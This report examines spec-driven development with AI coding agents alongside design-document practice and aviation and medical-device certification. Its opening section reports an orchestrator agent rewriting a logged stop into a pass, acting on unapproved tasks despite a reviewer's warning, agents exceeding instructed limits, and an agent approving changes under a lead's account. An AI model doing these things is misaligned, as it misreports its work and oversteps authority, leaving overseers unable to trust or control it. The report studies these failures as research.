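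One study examined the records of nine features in seven of the researchers' own projects. Five of the nine produced books, a research dossier or a research paper instead of software. The orchestrator flagged undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks.

| Main source of the undeclared change | Flagged checks |
|---|---|
| A program that synchronises files with cloud storage | 6 |
| The orchestrator, at the authors' request or with their permission | 3 |
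| A command that a task used to verify its result | 1 |
| The executor, which ran a syntax check nobody had asked for | 1 |

Very few of these involved an agent departing from the approved specification on its own. The check stopped work in only four of the 11 cases, and the synchronisation program caused three of those four.

The true number of undeclared changes is higher than 11, because Abdo and Brom found others that the orchestrator had recorded as declared. The orchestrator both ran the checks and wrote the log. It once logged a stop, then seconds later ran a script to change the entry to a pass. The script edited the wrong line, so the stop stayed in the log. The orchestrator still checked the next block four minutes later, without having heard from the authors.

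The orchestrator also started work that nobody had approved. In a book project, it asked whether to keep a chapter's original figures or replace them. It took an unclear reply as consent to replace them and added four tasks to the approved list. A reviewing agent warned that no one had approved these tasks, but the orchestrator edited them and sent them to the executor within two minutes. The authors later ordered it to undo the replacement.

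The reviewing agent also checked the documents themselves, and reported blocking defects, which should be fixed before approval, in 15 of the 20 it reviewed for the first time. Common defects were technical claims without evidence and acceptance criteria that depended on opinion. Nobody established how many of these defects were real, and the reviewer may have been too strict, since all but five of its 111 reports listed problems.

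The audit had no control group, so it can't show that the gates and checks prevented anything. The file check is also a narrow test of whether the agent built what was approved, because it only compares which files changed. A 60-minute session limit would pass even if the specification set a different limit, as long as the agent wrote it in a file it was allowed to edit.

Abdo and Brom suggest that ordinary software should run the checks and enforce the stops, so the model can't override them. They didn't test this, but they cite a study by Dhruv and colleagues in which agents often ignored limits that appeared only in their instructions. One loop with a limit of 30 runs ran 67 times.

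### Repeated audits against a frozen specification

Comparing the code with the approved text is a more direct check. *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* describes a software change for which an agent made this comparison 17 times. Joël Abenhaïm, whose company makes the agent, used it on a product with 717,725 lines of code. Closing a panel in this product used to stop the AI request running in it. Abenhaïm wanted the request to continue and the panel to show everything correctly when the user reopened it.

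The agent wrote a specification and compared it with the existing code in 14 audits. These led to about 85 corrections and increased the number of files the change would affect from 110 to 160. Abenhaïm then froze the specification, and the agent wrote the code. Another 17 audits compared the code with the frozen text and led to 116 corrections. The audits stopped because the last two found nothing. Nobody ran the program until then. It worked the first time and in about thirty later sessions. The work before that first run took three days and cost $2,430 in model use.

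The 116 corrections suggest that the first version of the code departed from the specification in many places, even though the specification was 55 pages long and the agent had audited it repeatedly. The number of corrections also rose and fell unpredictably:

10, 12, 9, 21, 2, 7, 8, 13, 6, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 10, 0, 0

The fifth audit found only two problems, but 62 more corrections followed. Some of those may have repaired damage done by earlier corrections. Still, one audit with few findings is weak evidence that the code matches the spec. The final two audits found no problems, but the fifteenth, just before them, found ten, so even two clean audits in a row aren't entirely reassuring.

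This is a single case with no comparison, reported by the person who built the tool. The approval was also very light, since Abenhaïm only skimmed the first draft of the specification. The only evidence that the specification was right comes from people using the program afterwards.

### What the tools can check

Several tools link the spec to the code or compare the two. They would react differently to a 60-minute session.

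| Check | What it compares | Does it notice the 60 minutes? |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement numbers in tasks | The task list with the requirements | No |
| Verify command run by a model | The code with the text of the spec | Often, but it may also reject correct code |
| Grabowski's drift gate | Links between files with the links the spec allows | No |
| Test of the expiry rule | The software's behaviour with an expected result | Yes, if the test itself is right |

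The requirement numbers in Kiro's task lists help a reviewer find the work for each requirement, and rules for aviation and medical devices require such links. But a ticked task shows only that the agent marked it as finished.

Verify commands such as OpenSpec's depend on a model's judgement. One practitioner told Agarwal and colleagues that such a command worked about half the time. Agarwal and colleagues add that when a requirement is ambiguous, a model can accept code that fits one reading of it but that the approver would reject.

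Models can also reject correct code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) tested whether models could tell, without running a short program, if it met its written requirements. Claude 4.5 Sonnet accepted only 2% to 7% of the faulty programs, depending on the benchmark, but rejected 26% to 59% of the correct ones. When it also had to explain its objections and propose a repair, it rejected 36% to 62% of the correct ones. Newer models may do much better, but the result is still a reason to be cautious about long lists of deviations, including Abenhaïm's 116, because an agent can "correct" code that was already right.

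*From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) describes a system Meta uses to score drift between what a developer wanted and what the agent built. One model infers the developer's intent, mainly from the conversation with the agent and linked documents. Another summarises the code change without access to that conversation. The system then compares the summary with the intent and assigns the change to one of five levels of drift. On 118 changes, it chose the same level as a human 64.4% of the time and was usually only one level off otherwise. It was good at recognising changes with no drift or severe drift, but poor at telling moderate from significant drift. A login page that works except for its time limit would probably fall in the middle of the scale. The summary might also describe the change only as "adds session expiry", which would leave the 60-minute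 limit out of the comparison.

Showing developers the score seems to help a little. Developers who saw it reduced drift by 5.76 points more, on a 100-point scale, than those who didn't. But they had chosen to use the new interface that displayed it, so they may already have been more careful.

Tests and scripts can check some clauses without a model. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* gives the example of a test that sends the same refund request twice and checks that only one entry appears in the accounts. If the spec forbids changes to the accounting module, a simple script can reject any change that touches it. Tests that agents write from specifications still miss many bugs. In *Grounding AI Agents in Contracts* (2026), an agent that worked from contracts wrote tests that caught 41.1% of known past bugs in one run and 63.2% in five, compared with 36.9% and 53.4%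 without contracts.

The drift gate in the table comes from *The Spec Growth Engine* (Grabowski, 2026). Each part of the software has its own spec, which lists the other parts it may use. A program reads the code to find which parts use which, and blocks the change if it finds a link the spec doesn't list or a file that belongs to no spec. The program doesn't use a model, so the same code always gets the same result. Grabowski writes that this makes drift a "structural impossibility", but that is true at most of the software's structure, not its behaviour. Code that sets a 30-minute session and code that sets a 60-minute one get the same result, because the links between files are identical. In the original design, behaviour that the spec promised but no test covered produced only a warning.

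The version in *Implementing the Spec Growth Engine* (Grabowski, 2026) is stricter because a part counts as "verified" only when it has passing tests for its acceptance criteria. In a demonstration, agents built a number-guessing game that passed the gate and all 43 tests. A model then compared the result with the written goal and found three gaps. No test checked whether the game stored data between runs, no test checked whether it used the network, and the specs left out a message that the goal required. After a repair, a second comparison found that nothing showed the secret number ever changed.

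This version also keeps a copy of each spec as last accepted, so an agent can't quietly rewrite a guarantee that other parts rely on. Such a change normally waits for a person to approve it. Acceptance criteria are less protected because, during an agent's run, the engine accepts changes to them by itself if the other checks pass. If the 30-minute limit appears only in an acceptance criterion, the agent could change it to 60 there, in the test and in the code, and all three would match. The gate's report can show the edit afterwards, but someone has to read it. A team that wants to approve such a change first can put the limit in the contract for that part of the software and mark the part as protected.

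## What do design documents and decision records in engineering teams show?

Software teams' practice of approving a document before writing code is much older than AI coding agents. First-hand accounts describe three kinds of document: Google's design documents, public proposals for changes to programming languages such as Rust and Python, and short records of single decisions. The documents give reasons as well as decisions, and colleagues can object to them before and after approval.

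### A Google design document

Malte Ubl explains the design document format in Industrial Empathy's *Design Docs at Google*. An engineer writes the document before coding starts, in about 10 to 20 pages for a larger project and one to three for a small one. It begins with facts about the existing systems, then lists goals and non-goals. A non-goal is a reasonable goal that the project has chosen not to pursue. For the password-reset email, a non-goal might be to help people who have also lost access to their mailbox.

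The design section focuses on trade-offs. Ubl advises against pasting in complete interface or database definitions because they quickly go out of date. The next section covers alternatives, and Ubl considers it one of the most important. Each alternative must be a design that could have achieved a similar result, and the author explains why its trade-offs are worse. Google also requires a separate privacy document and dedicated privacy and security reviews before launch. Other reviews range from comments by the author's team to a formal meeting with senior engineers.

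Ubl calls a document without trade-offs or alternatives an implementation manual, and thinks its author should probably have written the program instead. Kiro's design for the reset email, with its token table and mail queue, would be such a manual. An agent can build from it, but an approver can't tell whether anyone considered another design.

Stating non-goals seems to work well for agents. Abdo and Brom cite a pilot study by Qu and colleagues with 76 paired scenarios. When the prompt ended by stating what was authorised and what was out of scope, Claude Code, running the model GLM-4.6, never acted outside the request. Without that statement, it did so in 17.1% of runs.

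Google's engineers have trouble keeping their design documents current. Ubl recommends updating the document whenever building exposes a mistake in the design, but says people often put the change in a new document instead, and compares the result to the US Constitution and its amendments. *Design docs considered harmful* gives a harsher example of a document that fourteen people commented on and nobody updated, though this is an illustration rather than a count. Ubl says engineers who are new to a system still often begin by asking for its design document, since even an outdated one can explain the original thinking.

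### Rust's requests for comments

Anyone can propose a change to the programming language Rust by submitting a request for comments, or RFC. Turon (2016), in *Refining Rust's RFCs*, reported that about two proposals were accepted each week. According to Rust's guide to the process, proposals rarely get through the public discussion unchanged. Once the arguments are clear, a member of the responsible team moves to accept, reject or postpone the proposal. After the team's members sign off, a ten-day final comment period begins. A substantial new argument can still cancel the decision and send the proposal back.

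The Rust language team revised its detailed rules for objections in April 2026. Under its *FCP decisions*, one member can block a decision by raising a concern. If that member won't withdraw it, someone else can propose a resolution, which must begin with a summary that the objector would recognise as accurate. It then lists any changes and gives reasons for leaving the rest alone. If the proposal changes, the sign-off starts again, so nobody's approval carries over to text they haven't seen.

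Authors also record the ideas they rejected, so that anyone who later has the same idea can read why it was turned down. Rust's *RFC 3137* introduced a statement called let-else, which takes a value out of its container and leaves the current block of code if the value isn't there. A 2015 proposal for nearly the same feature first used the syntax `if !let`, but participants found this unclear, and the proposal changed partway through the discussion. *RFC 3137* covers ten alternatives under separate headings. One was to begin the statement with a new keyword such as `guard`. The RFC's author rejected this because programmers look for the word `let` to find where a name comes from.

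This process doesn't guarantee careful reading either. According to Rust's guide, many team members first study a proposal in depth when they have to sign off. Nick Cameron, a Rust developer, complains in *We need to talk about RFCs* that key decision makers often don't comment until the final comment period. The author may get requests for substantial changes long after the initial discussion has died down. When Cameron wrote this, 54 proposals had been open for more than a year.

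An accepted RFC only gives developers permission to build. They follow the work in a separate tracking issue, described in Rust's *RFC Merge Procedure*, and the team decides later whether to make the feature permanent. Cameron says the feature is often very different by then. The accepted RFC doesn't show whether anyone built the feature or whether the code matches the RFC. The later decision therefore matters a great deal, although Cameron finds it gets less attention from outside the team.

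One design request for let-else came after the approval and was about the order in which a program discards temporary values. Developers turned it into a permanent test, Rust's *Drop order tests for let else*, and linked to the request in the test's comments. Anyone who later breaks the test can look up who asked for the behaviour and why.

### What reviewers missed in a Python proposal

Python's developers decide on major changes based on documents called Python Enhancement Proposals, or PEPs. The programmer who implemented one of these, PEP 649, published a list of omissions and errors in the approved text.

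The proposal concerns annotations, which are notes in Python code about what kind of value something holds. Here, `owner` may hold a Person:

```
owner: Person | None = None
class Person: ...
```

Python used to evaluate the annotation when it reached the first line, and stopped with an error because Person wasn't defined yet. Under PEP 649, Python evaluates the annotation only when a program accesses it.

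Larry Hastings (2021), who wrote PEP 649, said that feedback on the first draft had led to "some dramatic changes". Hastings explained in *PEP 649* (2021) that the second draft let annotations refer to any variable they could see under the existing rules, including local ones. Hastings had also built a prototype. But the Python Steering Council, which decides on such proposals, wrote in *Does PEP 563 or 649 satisfy static and dynamic typing needs?* that it lacked the information to choose between this proposal and an older one. It later accepted PEP 649 tentatively. Greg, writing for the council in *PEP 649*, gave people three months to object and asked especially about projects that read annotations while a program runs. The council gave its final acceptance in 2023.

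Zijlstra (2024), in *PEP 749*, then listed ten changes and additions. The table shows six of the problems behind them.

| Topic | Approved text | What came up later |
|---|---|---|
| Python's interactive console | Python evaluates annotations at once, for simplicity. | The example above works in a file but fails when someone enters it line by line. |
| Annotations inside an "if" | Supporting them is "untenable". | The maintainer of SQLAlchemy, a widely used library, reported that they are common. Developers then found a way to support them. |
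| Metaclasses, which control how other classes behave | Python stores a class's annotations only when something asks for them. | Tests of the first implementation gave erratic results. |
| Deleting an object's annotations | Nothing | Zijlstra had to choose what happens. |
| The older way of delaying annotations | Python will eventually drop it. | There was no detailed plan, and switching it off at once would break working programs. |
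| Type aliases and similar features | Nothing | Python 3.12 and 3.13 added them after Hastings wrote the proposal. |

Some of these are omissions, but the console rule was explicit. Anyone who read it could understand it, though its consequences for a beginner who pastes in two lines were much harder to see. The decision about "if" rested on a belief about what was feasible, and it remained unchanged through three months in which the council was asking for exactly this kind of objection. With the new type aliases, circumstances changed after approval.

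Review may also have removed something useful from *PEP 649*. When the implementer started work, they noted in the PEP's discussion that the text contained very little about the special import programmers would use during the transition. They believed an earlier version had proposed one.

The reviewers still did well on the main question, since Zijlstra kept the general design and called it excellent. The problems were mostly in special cases, and some remained undiscovered after two years of discussion and a prototype. This is a single case, and a typical feature, such as a password-reset page, should have fewer problems because it has far fewer users and special cases than a programming language.

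The second approval worked differently from the first. A participant in the *PEP 749* discussion argued that an idea that seems good in principle can fail once existing libraries adapt to it, so the Python Steering Council should ratify details that developers had already shown to work. The council accepted the corrections in May 2025, asking only for minor clarifications in its *PEP 749* announcement.

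### Decision records and lost reasons

Michael Nygard proposed a much shorter document in Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011). An architecture decision record, or ADR, covers one significant decision in one or two pages, and the team keeps it in the same repository as the code. Martin Fowler, in *Architecture Decision Record*, recommends a single page. In Nygard's format, a record for the reset email might read:

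> **ADR 7: Ending sessions after a password reset**
>
> **Context:** Some users reset their password because a thief knows the old one. Others have only forgotten it and want to stay logged in on their phones. The server can't tell them apart.
>
> **Decision:** We will end all other sessions when a user resets the password.
>
> **Status:** Accepted
>
> **Consequences:** A thief who is logged in loses access. Every user has to log in again on their other devices, and some will complain.

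Nygard wants the record to list a decision's drawbacks as well as its benefits. If the team later changes the decision, it keeps the old record, marks it as superseded, and adds a reference to the new one.

Suppose nobody wrote ADR 7, and a year later there are many complaints about phones. A developer who finds the rule in the code can keep it without knowing whether it still matters, or remove it without knowing what it was for. Nygard calls these blind acceptance and blind reversal. A coding agent told to "stop logging people out of their phones after a reset" would probably remove the rule, since there is no mention of a thief in the code.

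The early evidence for decision records is thin. Nygard's company had used them for about three months, on projects that six to ten developers had passed through, all of whom said they appreciated the context. Runde and Keeling's account of why they adopted decision records at IBM shows that the need was real, but not that the records met it. Runde had spent two months chasing people by chat, email and phone to learn what the team could build, and Keeling recalls that many decisions "were made in a vacuum".

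Coding agents now produce many more change records, but Agarwal and colleagues observe that most of the archived ones describe what changed and not why. Such a record would state that a reset now ends all other sessions, but it would not mention the thief who is the reason for the change. They make this observation in their discussion and give no percentage, so the size of the majority is unclear. OpenSpec also keeps a proposal with each change, which may contain some of the reasons.

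Version control is a poor substitute for decision records. Agarwal and colleagues point out that history can disappear when someone renames a file or combines several commits into one, and that developers don't commonly read old commits. An agent typically sees only the current files, so a reason that exists only in an old commit message, a chat or somebody's memory of a meeting is unlikely to reach it. The short text files that Nygard keeps beside the code suit agents well, provided they notice when a record is marked as superseded.

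### Writing as if the design had been rational

In 1986, David Parnas and Paul Clements published "A Rational Design Process: How and Why to Fake It". As Agarwal and colleagues summarise it, the paper argues that teams should keep design documentation current and write it as if the system had been designed rationally, while still recording which alternatives the designers considered and why they rejected them. qhana-plugin-runner's *Use Markdown Architectural Decision Records* still cites the paper to explain why the project keeps records.

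PEP 649 shows the problem Parnas and Clements were trying to avoid, because a reader now needs the original proposal for the general design and a second document for the corrections. They would presumably prefer one document that says the console delays evaluating annotations, as Python does elsewhere, and notes why the developers dropped the earlier rule. An approver could check that version more easily and would lose little by not knowing who discovered the problem or when.

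Their advice is easier to follow than it was in 1986 because an agent can do the rewriting, the usual obstacle, in minutes. It is also riskier. A human author who tidies up the story afterwards usually took part in the decisions or can ask someone who did, but an agent can write a fluent justification for a choice that nobody considered, as with the race-track gloves in Eberhardt's Spec Kit documents. A team could let the agent keep the description current but get the reasons from the people making the decisions, as they make them. Where no reason exists, writing "not recorded" helps a later reader more than inventing a plausible one.

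### What survives when an agent drafts and builds

Rejected alternatives are probably the easiest part to keep. None of the practitioners that Agarwal and colleagues interviewed described a tool that presents alternative designs or records rejected ones, but nothing prevents a tool from doing so. In Abdo and Brom's workflow, the agent interviews the user, one question per message, before it writes the decision record with its discarded options. The quality of those options is harder to ensure. People proposed many of the alternatives in the let-else RFC because they wanted them, whereas an agent can add weak ones to make its own choice look good. Zijlstra's comparison of three solutions to the metaclass problem is more convincing because developers had written code for each, and such a comparison takes much less work with agents.

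Argument is harder to reproduce. An agent could follow Rust's template by summarising an approver's objection, listing the changes and defending what it left unchanged. But if it rewrites the spec whenever the approver objects, there is no argument to record, and the approver never learns whether there was a good reason for the original choice.

The SQLAlchemy maintainer contributed a fact about other people's code that Python's own developers had missed or underrated. Specs in public repositories usually seem to have one author and no outside reader, which leaves no obvious way for such a fact to be added. A reviewer's name in the record also doesn't guarantee that the person did the review. Abdo and Brom cite a twelve-week study of a financial technology startup that required someone other than the author to review each change. For 71 of the 263 changes merged under this rule, the only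 approval came from an agent using the technical lead's account.

Zijlstra could also object to the approved text while implementing it, and had the standing to propose a replacement. An agent needs a workflow that lets it object in a similar way. Abdo and Brom instruct the agent that carries out each task to stop when in doubt, and to record problems it notices without fixing them. Their workflow had no rule for amending the task list during a round of work, but the coordinating agents added numbered amendments, which Abdo and Brom approved. Wang and Zhang found that agents did better after a message invited them to advise on the text, which suggests that explicitly asking for objections helps.

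What the agent and the user learn during the work also has to be saved. In Abdo and Brom's workflow, only the final archiving stage may add lessons to the project's memory, and four of the nine features reached it. The other five kept their initial reasons, because the original decision records exist from the first stage. The lessons most at risk are those that came up during building, which for PEP 649 were important enough to need a second proposal.

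## How do aviation and medical-device rules tie approval to code?

Most software teams decide for themselves how closely their code has to follow an approved document, but a company that writes software for an airliner has to convince a regulator that its code follows one. It usually does this by following DO-178C, a standard that the American aviation standards body RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, completed in 2011. *AC 20-115D*, a circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes the standard as a set of objectives, activities that can achieve them, and evidence that a company has achieved them.

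Holloway and Graydon (2018) point out in *Explicate '78* that the activities are only suggestions. They reconstructed the argument for why meeting the objectives should make software acceptable. The number of objectives that apply depends on the software's level, which a separate safety assessment sets according to the worst effect a fault could have on the aircraft.

| Level | Worst effect of a fault | Main additions |
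|---|---|---|
| E | None | No objectives |
| D | Minor | Checks of high-level requirements, and tests against them |
| C | Major | Checks of low-level requirements and source code, and tests that run every statement |
| B | Hazardous | Independent checks of requirements and code, and tests that take every decision both ways |
| A | Catastrophic | More independent checks, and tests that show the effect of every condition |

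### From a fuel warning to lines of code

Suppose an aircraft needs a low-fuel light. (The example is invented and much simpler than a real one.)

| Document | Text |
|---|---|
| System requirement | Warn the crew when the tank holds less than 500 kg of fuel and the engine is running. |
| High-level requirement | The software shall turn on the light within two seconds of the fuel signal falling below 500 kg while the engine signal is on. |
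| Low-level requirement | Read the fuel signal every half second. If it is below 500 and engine_on is true, set low_fuel_light to on. |
| Derived requirement | Ignore a reading that differs by more than 50 kg from the last accepted one. |

Reviewers compare the high-level requirements with the system requirements and check that the high-level requirements are accurate and consistent. From Level C upwards, they also check that each requirement is verifiable. These checks address much of the ambiguity that an approver might otherwise pass on to the programmer, but Holloway and Graydon note that DO-178C never defines "accurate". They also found no objective that directly requires anyone to show that the requirements are complete.

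The system requirement comes from outside DO-178C. If 500 kg of fuel isn't enough to reach an airport, a company can follow the standard perfectly and still build a light that comes on too late. The system's developers are responsible for validating that figure, usually under a separate standard, ARP4754.

Low-level requirements cover the decisions that a specification would otherwise leave to the programmer. George Romanski, who runs the certification company Verocel, says in Wong's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment* that these requirements should be detailed enough to write the code from directly. Some of the decisions go beyond anything in the higher-level documents, and DO-178C calls the requirements that result from them derived requirements.

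The 50 kg rule is one. Fuel sloshes when an aircraft turns, which can make the low-fuel light flicker, so an engineer adds a filter that rejects any reading more than 50 kg away from the last accepted one. Suppose the last accepted reading is 540 kg, and the sensor then fails for three minutes while the engine burns 60 kg. The next reading is 480 kg, which the filter rejects because it differs by 60 kg. Every later reading is lower still, so the filter rejects those too, and the light never comes on.

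According to the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), developers must state the reason for each derived requirement and send it to the people responsible for the system, including those who assess its safety. FAA engineers then look for an explicit response. This gives someone who knows how fuel sensors fail a chance to object before the filter is in an aircraft. The process works only if the engineer recognises that the filter needs its own requirement, and an engineer could easily regard it as an implementation detail.

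Following traceability links from requirements to code shows whether developers missed a requirement, and following them back shows whether any code has no requirement behind it. The second check helps ensure that developers build "only what is required", as NASA puts it. Like the requirement numbers in Kiro's task lists, the links can't show that the code is right. For example, the low-fuel requirement could link to a function that wrongly turns on the light at 50 kg.

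Requirements-based tests should catch that mistake, because the tester takes the expected result from the requirement, not the code. At Level C and above, the tests cover both high-level and low-level requirements. If an engineer had written 50 by mistake in the low-level requirement, the code would match it and pass the low-level test, but it would fail the high-level test. Code that an agent writes from one approved spec has no second level of requirements to be tested against. Requirements-based tests also have to include abnormal inputs, which gives a tester some reason to try a failed fuel sensor.

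At Level B, DO-178C also requires independence for many of the checks, so someone other than the author has to confirm that each document follows from the one above it and that the code follows from the low-level requirements. Otherwise an engineer who misread the system requirement could repeat the mistake in every later document and approve it each time.

DO-178C also requires developers to assess how later software changes affect the system requirements, and to report their findings to the people responsible for those requirements. This helps prevent spec decay and gives those people a chance to stop a change that would make the approved requirements wrong.

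### Code that no requirement explains

So far, the tests show that the software does what the requirements say. It may also do something else. Suppose the code contains this line:

```
if (fuel < 500 && engine_on && !maintenance_mode) low_fuel_light = ON;
```

No requirement mentions a maintenance mode. Perhaps the programmer copied the line from another aircraft's code. Someone testing the code against the requirements would probably try the first three cases below but has no reason to try the fourth.

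| Fuel below 500 kg | Engine running | Maintenance mode | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Off | On |
| No | Yes | Off | Off |
| Yes | No | Off | Off |
| Yes | Yes | On | Off |

Structural coverage analysis identifies which parts of the code the requirements-based tests exercise. Level C requires statement coverage, where the tests run every statement. The first case is enough to cover this line. Level B also requires decision coverage, where the whole condition must be true in one test and false in another. The first two cases meet that requirement without revealing the maintenance mode.

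Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which NASA also requires for its safety-critical software. The tests must show that each condition can change the result by itself. For maintenance mode, only the fourth case can show this, and no requirement calls for that test, so the analysis reports a gap and somebody has to find out why the maintenance mode is there. For n independent conditions, MC/DC takes at least n + 1 tests, compared with 2ⁿ to try every combination. With ten conditions, that is at least 11 tests instead of 1,024.

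The weaker measures can also expose unspecified code, depending on how the programmer wrote it. If the maintenance mode had its own block of statements, no requirements-based test would run it, and even the statement coverage required at Level C would be incomplete.

The team has to determine whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code is what the FAA calls extraneous, meaning that it traces to no requirement. The code may also be deactivated, meaning that it was included on purpose but not for use in this aircraft, and then the team must make sure it can't interfere with the rest. Adding a test just to run the line would defeat the purpose. For example, the random inputs of a property-based test might turn maintenance mode on even though no one decided it should exist. If the team keeps maintenance mode and writes a requirement for it, that will probably be a derived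 requirement, so the safety assessors will see it.

Coverage can be complete even when a requirement is missing or the code is wrong. If nobody thought of a failed fuel sensor, there may be no requirement, code or test for one, and coverage will still be 100%. The faulty filter could also be fully covered, since a test with one sudden jump in the reading would run it.

### Design controls for medical devices

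The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) rules for medical devices cover code in less detail than DO-178C. They cover more of what DO-178C leaves to ARP4754, including whether the requirements suit the people who will use the device.

These rules, known as design controls, used to be in section 820.30 of the federal regulations. The Quality Management System Regulation replaced that text on February 2, 2026. The new regulation mainly incorporates an international standard, ISO 13485, by reference, according to FDA's *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024). FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2026) describes the new requirements, taken together, as "substantially similar" to the old ones. But inspectors may now read a manufacturer's internal audits and management reviews, which the old regulation exempted from inspection.

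Tartal, in *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*, a presentation for the FDA, takes a portable device through the process.

| Stage | What the regulation requires | Tartal's example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Requirements that are complete, unambiguous, checkable and free of conflicts | The weight is "3 lb ± 1 kg". The team notices the mixed units and changes it to 3 lb ± 1 lb. |
| Output | A design that meets the inputs, with acceptance criteria | The device weighs 3.2 lb. |
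| Review | A suitable team judges whether the results can meet the requirements | The team learns that lifeguards and the Coast Guard will carry it with other equipment. It adds a requirement that the device fit a particular emergency bag. |
| Verification | Evidence that the outputs meet the inputs | The device fits in the packed bag. |
| Validation | Evidence, before release, that the device suits its intended use | Coast Guard personnel carry production units and report that the extra weight is negligible. |
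| Change | Review, verification or validation as appropriate, and approval before the change takes effect | The device must now fit a life-vest pocket, so the team tests it with the vests. |

At 3.2 lb, the device met its weight requirement from the start, but comparing it with the specification would not have revealed that people needed to fit it into a bag. The review added that requirement after a design existed, and the later trial tested whether it was the right one. Approving the inputs is therefore an early judgment that the manufacturer has to check again with real users.

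The manufacturer keeps the records in a design and development file, the new counterpart of the design history file. The file must contain or refer to evidence that the device and any later changes met the requirements. The rules apply to all devices in the two higher risk classes, and to those in the lowest class if software automates them. The stages above include no equivalent of structural coverage, so code that nobody requested could go unnoticed more easily than under DO-178C at Level A.

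The FDA also expects design review teams to be independent in their decisions, according to an attendee's notes on an *FDA Town Hall* (2026). The notes don't cover how independent a small company's reviewers have to be.

### What goes wrong despite the rules

Some evidence suggests that design controls are useful. Tartal cites an FDA study which concluded that adequate design controls might have prevented 44% of voluntary recalls between October 1983 and September 1989. The people assessing each recall already knew what had gone wrong, which tends to make such judgments optimistic. The controls took effect in 1997. Design and software were still among the most common causes of recalls from 2003 to 2012, but without recall rates from before and after 1997, this doesn't show whether the controls helped.

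*Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical, embedded systems* (Lutz, 1993) examined 87 safety-related software errors from the Voyager spacecraft and 122 from Galileo. The errors came most often from misunderstandings about how the software interacted with the rest of the system, or from differences between the documented requirements and what the spacecraft needed, in which case code that correctly implemented the requirements would still have been wrong.

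Testers found these errors during integration and system testing. Earlier tests had presumably removed many ordinary coding mistakes, so Lutz's sample can't show how common those were. A later summary of the paper, *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017), notes that the process worked in one sense, because testing caught the problems before deployment. An approver is supposed to catch them much earlier, though, and even careful projects may be unable to do so. Lutz and Mikulski (2004), in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, write that engineers continue to discover requirements after deployment.

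The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when a function changes and its safety assessment isn't updated to match. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, according to Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019). MCAS, a function that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots, had activated in both crashes.

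Boeing originally designed MCAS for a type of tight turn at high speed, then modified it for use at low speed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the findings of a panel of NASA experts and regulators from ten jurisdictions, describes how MCAS went from "relatively benign" to much more aggressive. Its safety and hazard assessments did not consistently reflect these changes. Boeing also did not adequately review its design assumptions or identify how the changes might add to the pilots' workload.

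The safety issues listed in the FAA's review (FAA, 2022) include MCAS's dependence on a single sensor, its repeated commands and how far it could adjust the aircraft's trim. All three were design decisions, so the requirements themselves needed to change.

A false assumption about people, part of K in Zave and Jackson's terms, also contributed to the two accidents. Following FAA guidance, Boeing assumed that pilots would immediately adjust the trim if they felt strong forces on the controls. The crews' actions didn't match this assumption. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, likewise found that the pilots' responses didn't match the assumptions in Boeing's hazard assessments. Boeing had also removed information about MCAS from the draft operating manual, so the FAA group that assessed pilot training didn't fully know about the function.

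Boeing had chosen to follow ARP4754A, the version of the system-level standard then in use, but this was evidently not enough. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the documents were so fragmented that it was hard to tell whether Boeing had fully shown compliance, and that Boeing had never presented MCAS to the FAA as one complete function. The FAA had delegated many approvals to Boeing employees, some of whom reportedly worked under undue pressure, and it knew too little about MCAS to independently judge Boeing's plans for certifying it.

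After the crashes, Boeing produced an integrated safety assessment dated August 2020, which a board of experts accepted, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). Such an assessment would have been much more useful before the first approval.

The panel reviewed certification, not the cause of the crashes, and its chairman only asked whether poor communication had played a role. But the sequence is a familiar risk in spec-driven development. When a requirement changes, Kiro's "Refine" button doesn't reopen the earlier judgment that the feature was safe to build, and in most projects nobody has written that judgment down.

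### What the rigour costs

Public figures for the cost of following DO-178C are hard to find, but the required records give some idea of the work. The standard describes 22 kinds, including plans, test results and problem reports. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, says in its *DO-178C Guidance* that higher software levels require more testing and documentation.

Holloway and Graydon warn that a company wastes resources if it treats software as Level A when a fault would have only a minor effect. They also mention anecdotal reports that the effort needed for approval varies, perhaps because some assessors want more proof than others that each record is sound.

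It is hard to know which parts of this work a team could drop. When the committee behind DO-178C tried to write down the reasons for its objectives, members largely agreed that the objectives were necessary but disagreed about why, and disagreed even more about which levels each should apply to. Without agreed reasons or a comparison of projects with and without a given step, a team that borrows only the easy steps for its agent workflow may leave out the ones that matter most.

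### What could carry over to coding agents

Much of the paperwork is now easier to produce. *DO-178C Traceability* describes an extension for Spec Kit in which a model drafts the requirements, design and test procedures, and a person reviews them. Ordinary scripts check the links and look for gaps, so these checks, like Grabowski's drift gate, don't depend on a model's judgement. The developer says the drafting takes hours instead of months. Hundreds of tests show that the scripts work, but they can't show that the requirements are good.

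Structural coverage may be the most useful practice to borrow. Agents often add behaviour that nobody requested, and a coverage report can reveal some of it by showing which code the tests never ran, so nobody has to read all the code. This works only if the tests come from the approved criteria, since tests that an agent derives from its own code will cover the unrequested behaviour too.

An agent can also make the gap disappear by adding a requirement. After it writes "the light stays off in maintenance mode" into the spec, the code, test and requirement all match. DO-178C allows a team to add a missing requirement, but someone outside the programming team must then consider its effect on safety. An agent workflow that copies the coverage rule should therefore also treat new requirements as derived requirements, each with a stated reason and a person who can refuse it. For a low-risk website,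 a list of a few lines for the approver could be enough.

Other parts depend on people and institutions that a typical software team doesn't have. An aircraft maker has safety engineers who don't write the software and a regulator that can refuse to certify the aircraft. It is also accountable if its assessment is wrong. A software team can follow the same procedure by having a second agent session review the work, but that reviewer may not be independent, since two sessions of the same model are likely to have the same gaps in their knowledge. Human reviewers can also lose their independence when they work for the company whose product they are approving, as happened with the 737 MAX.

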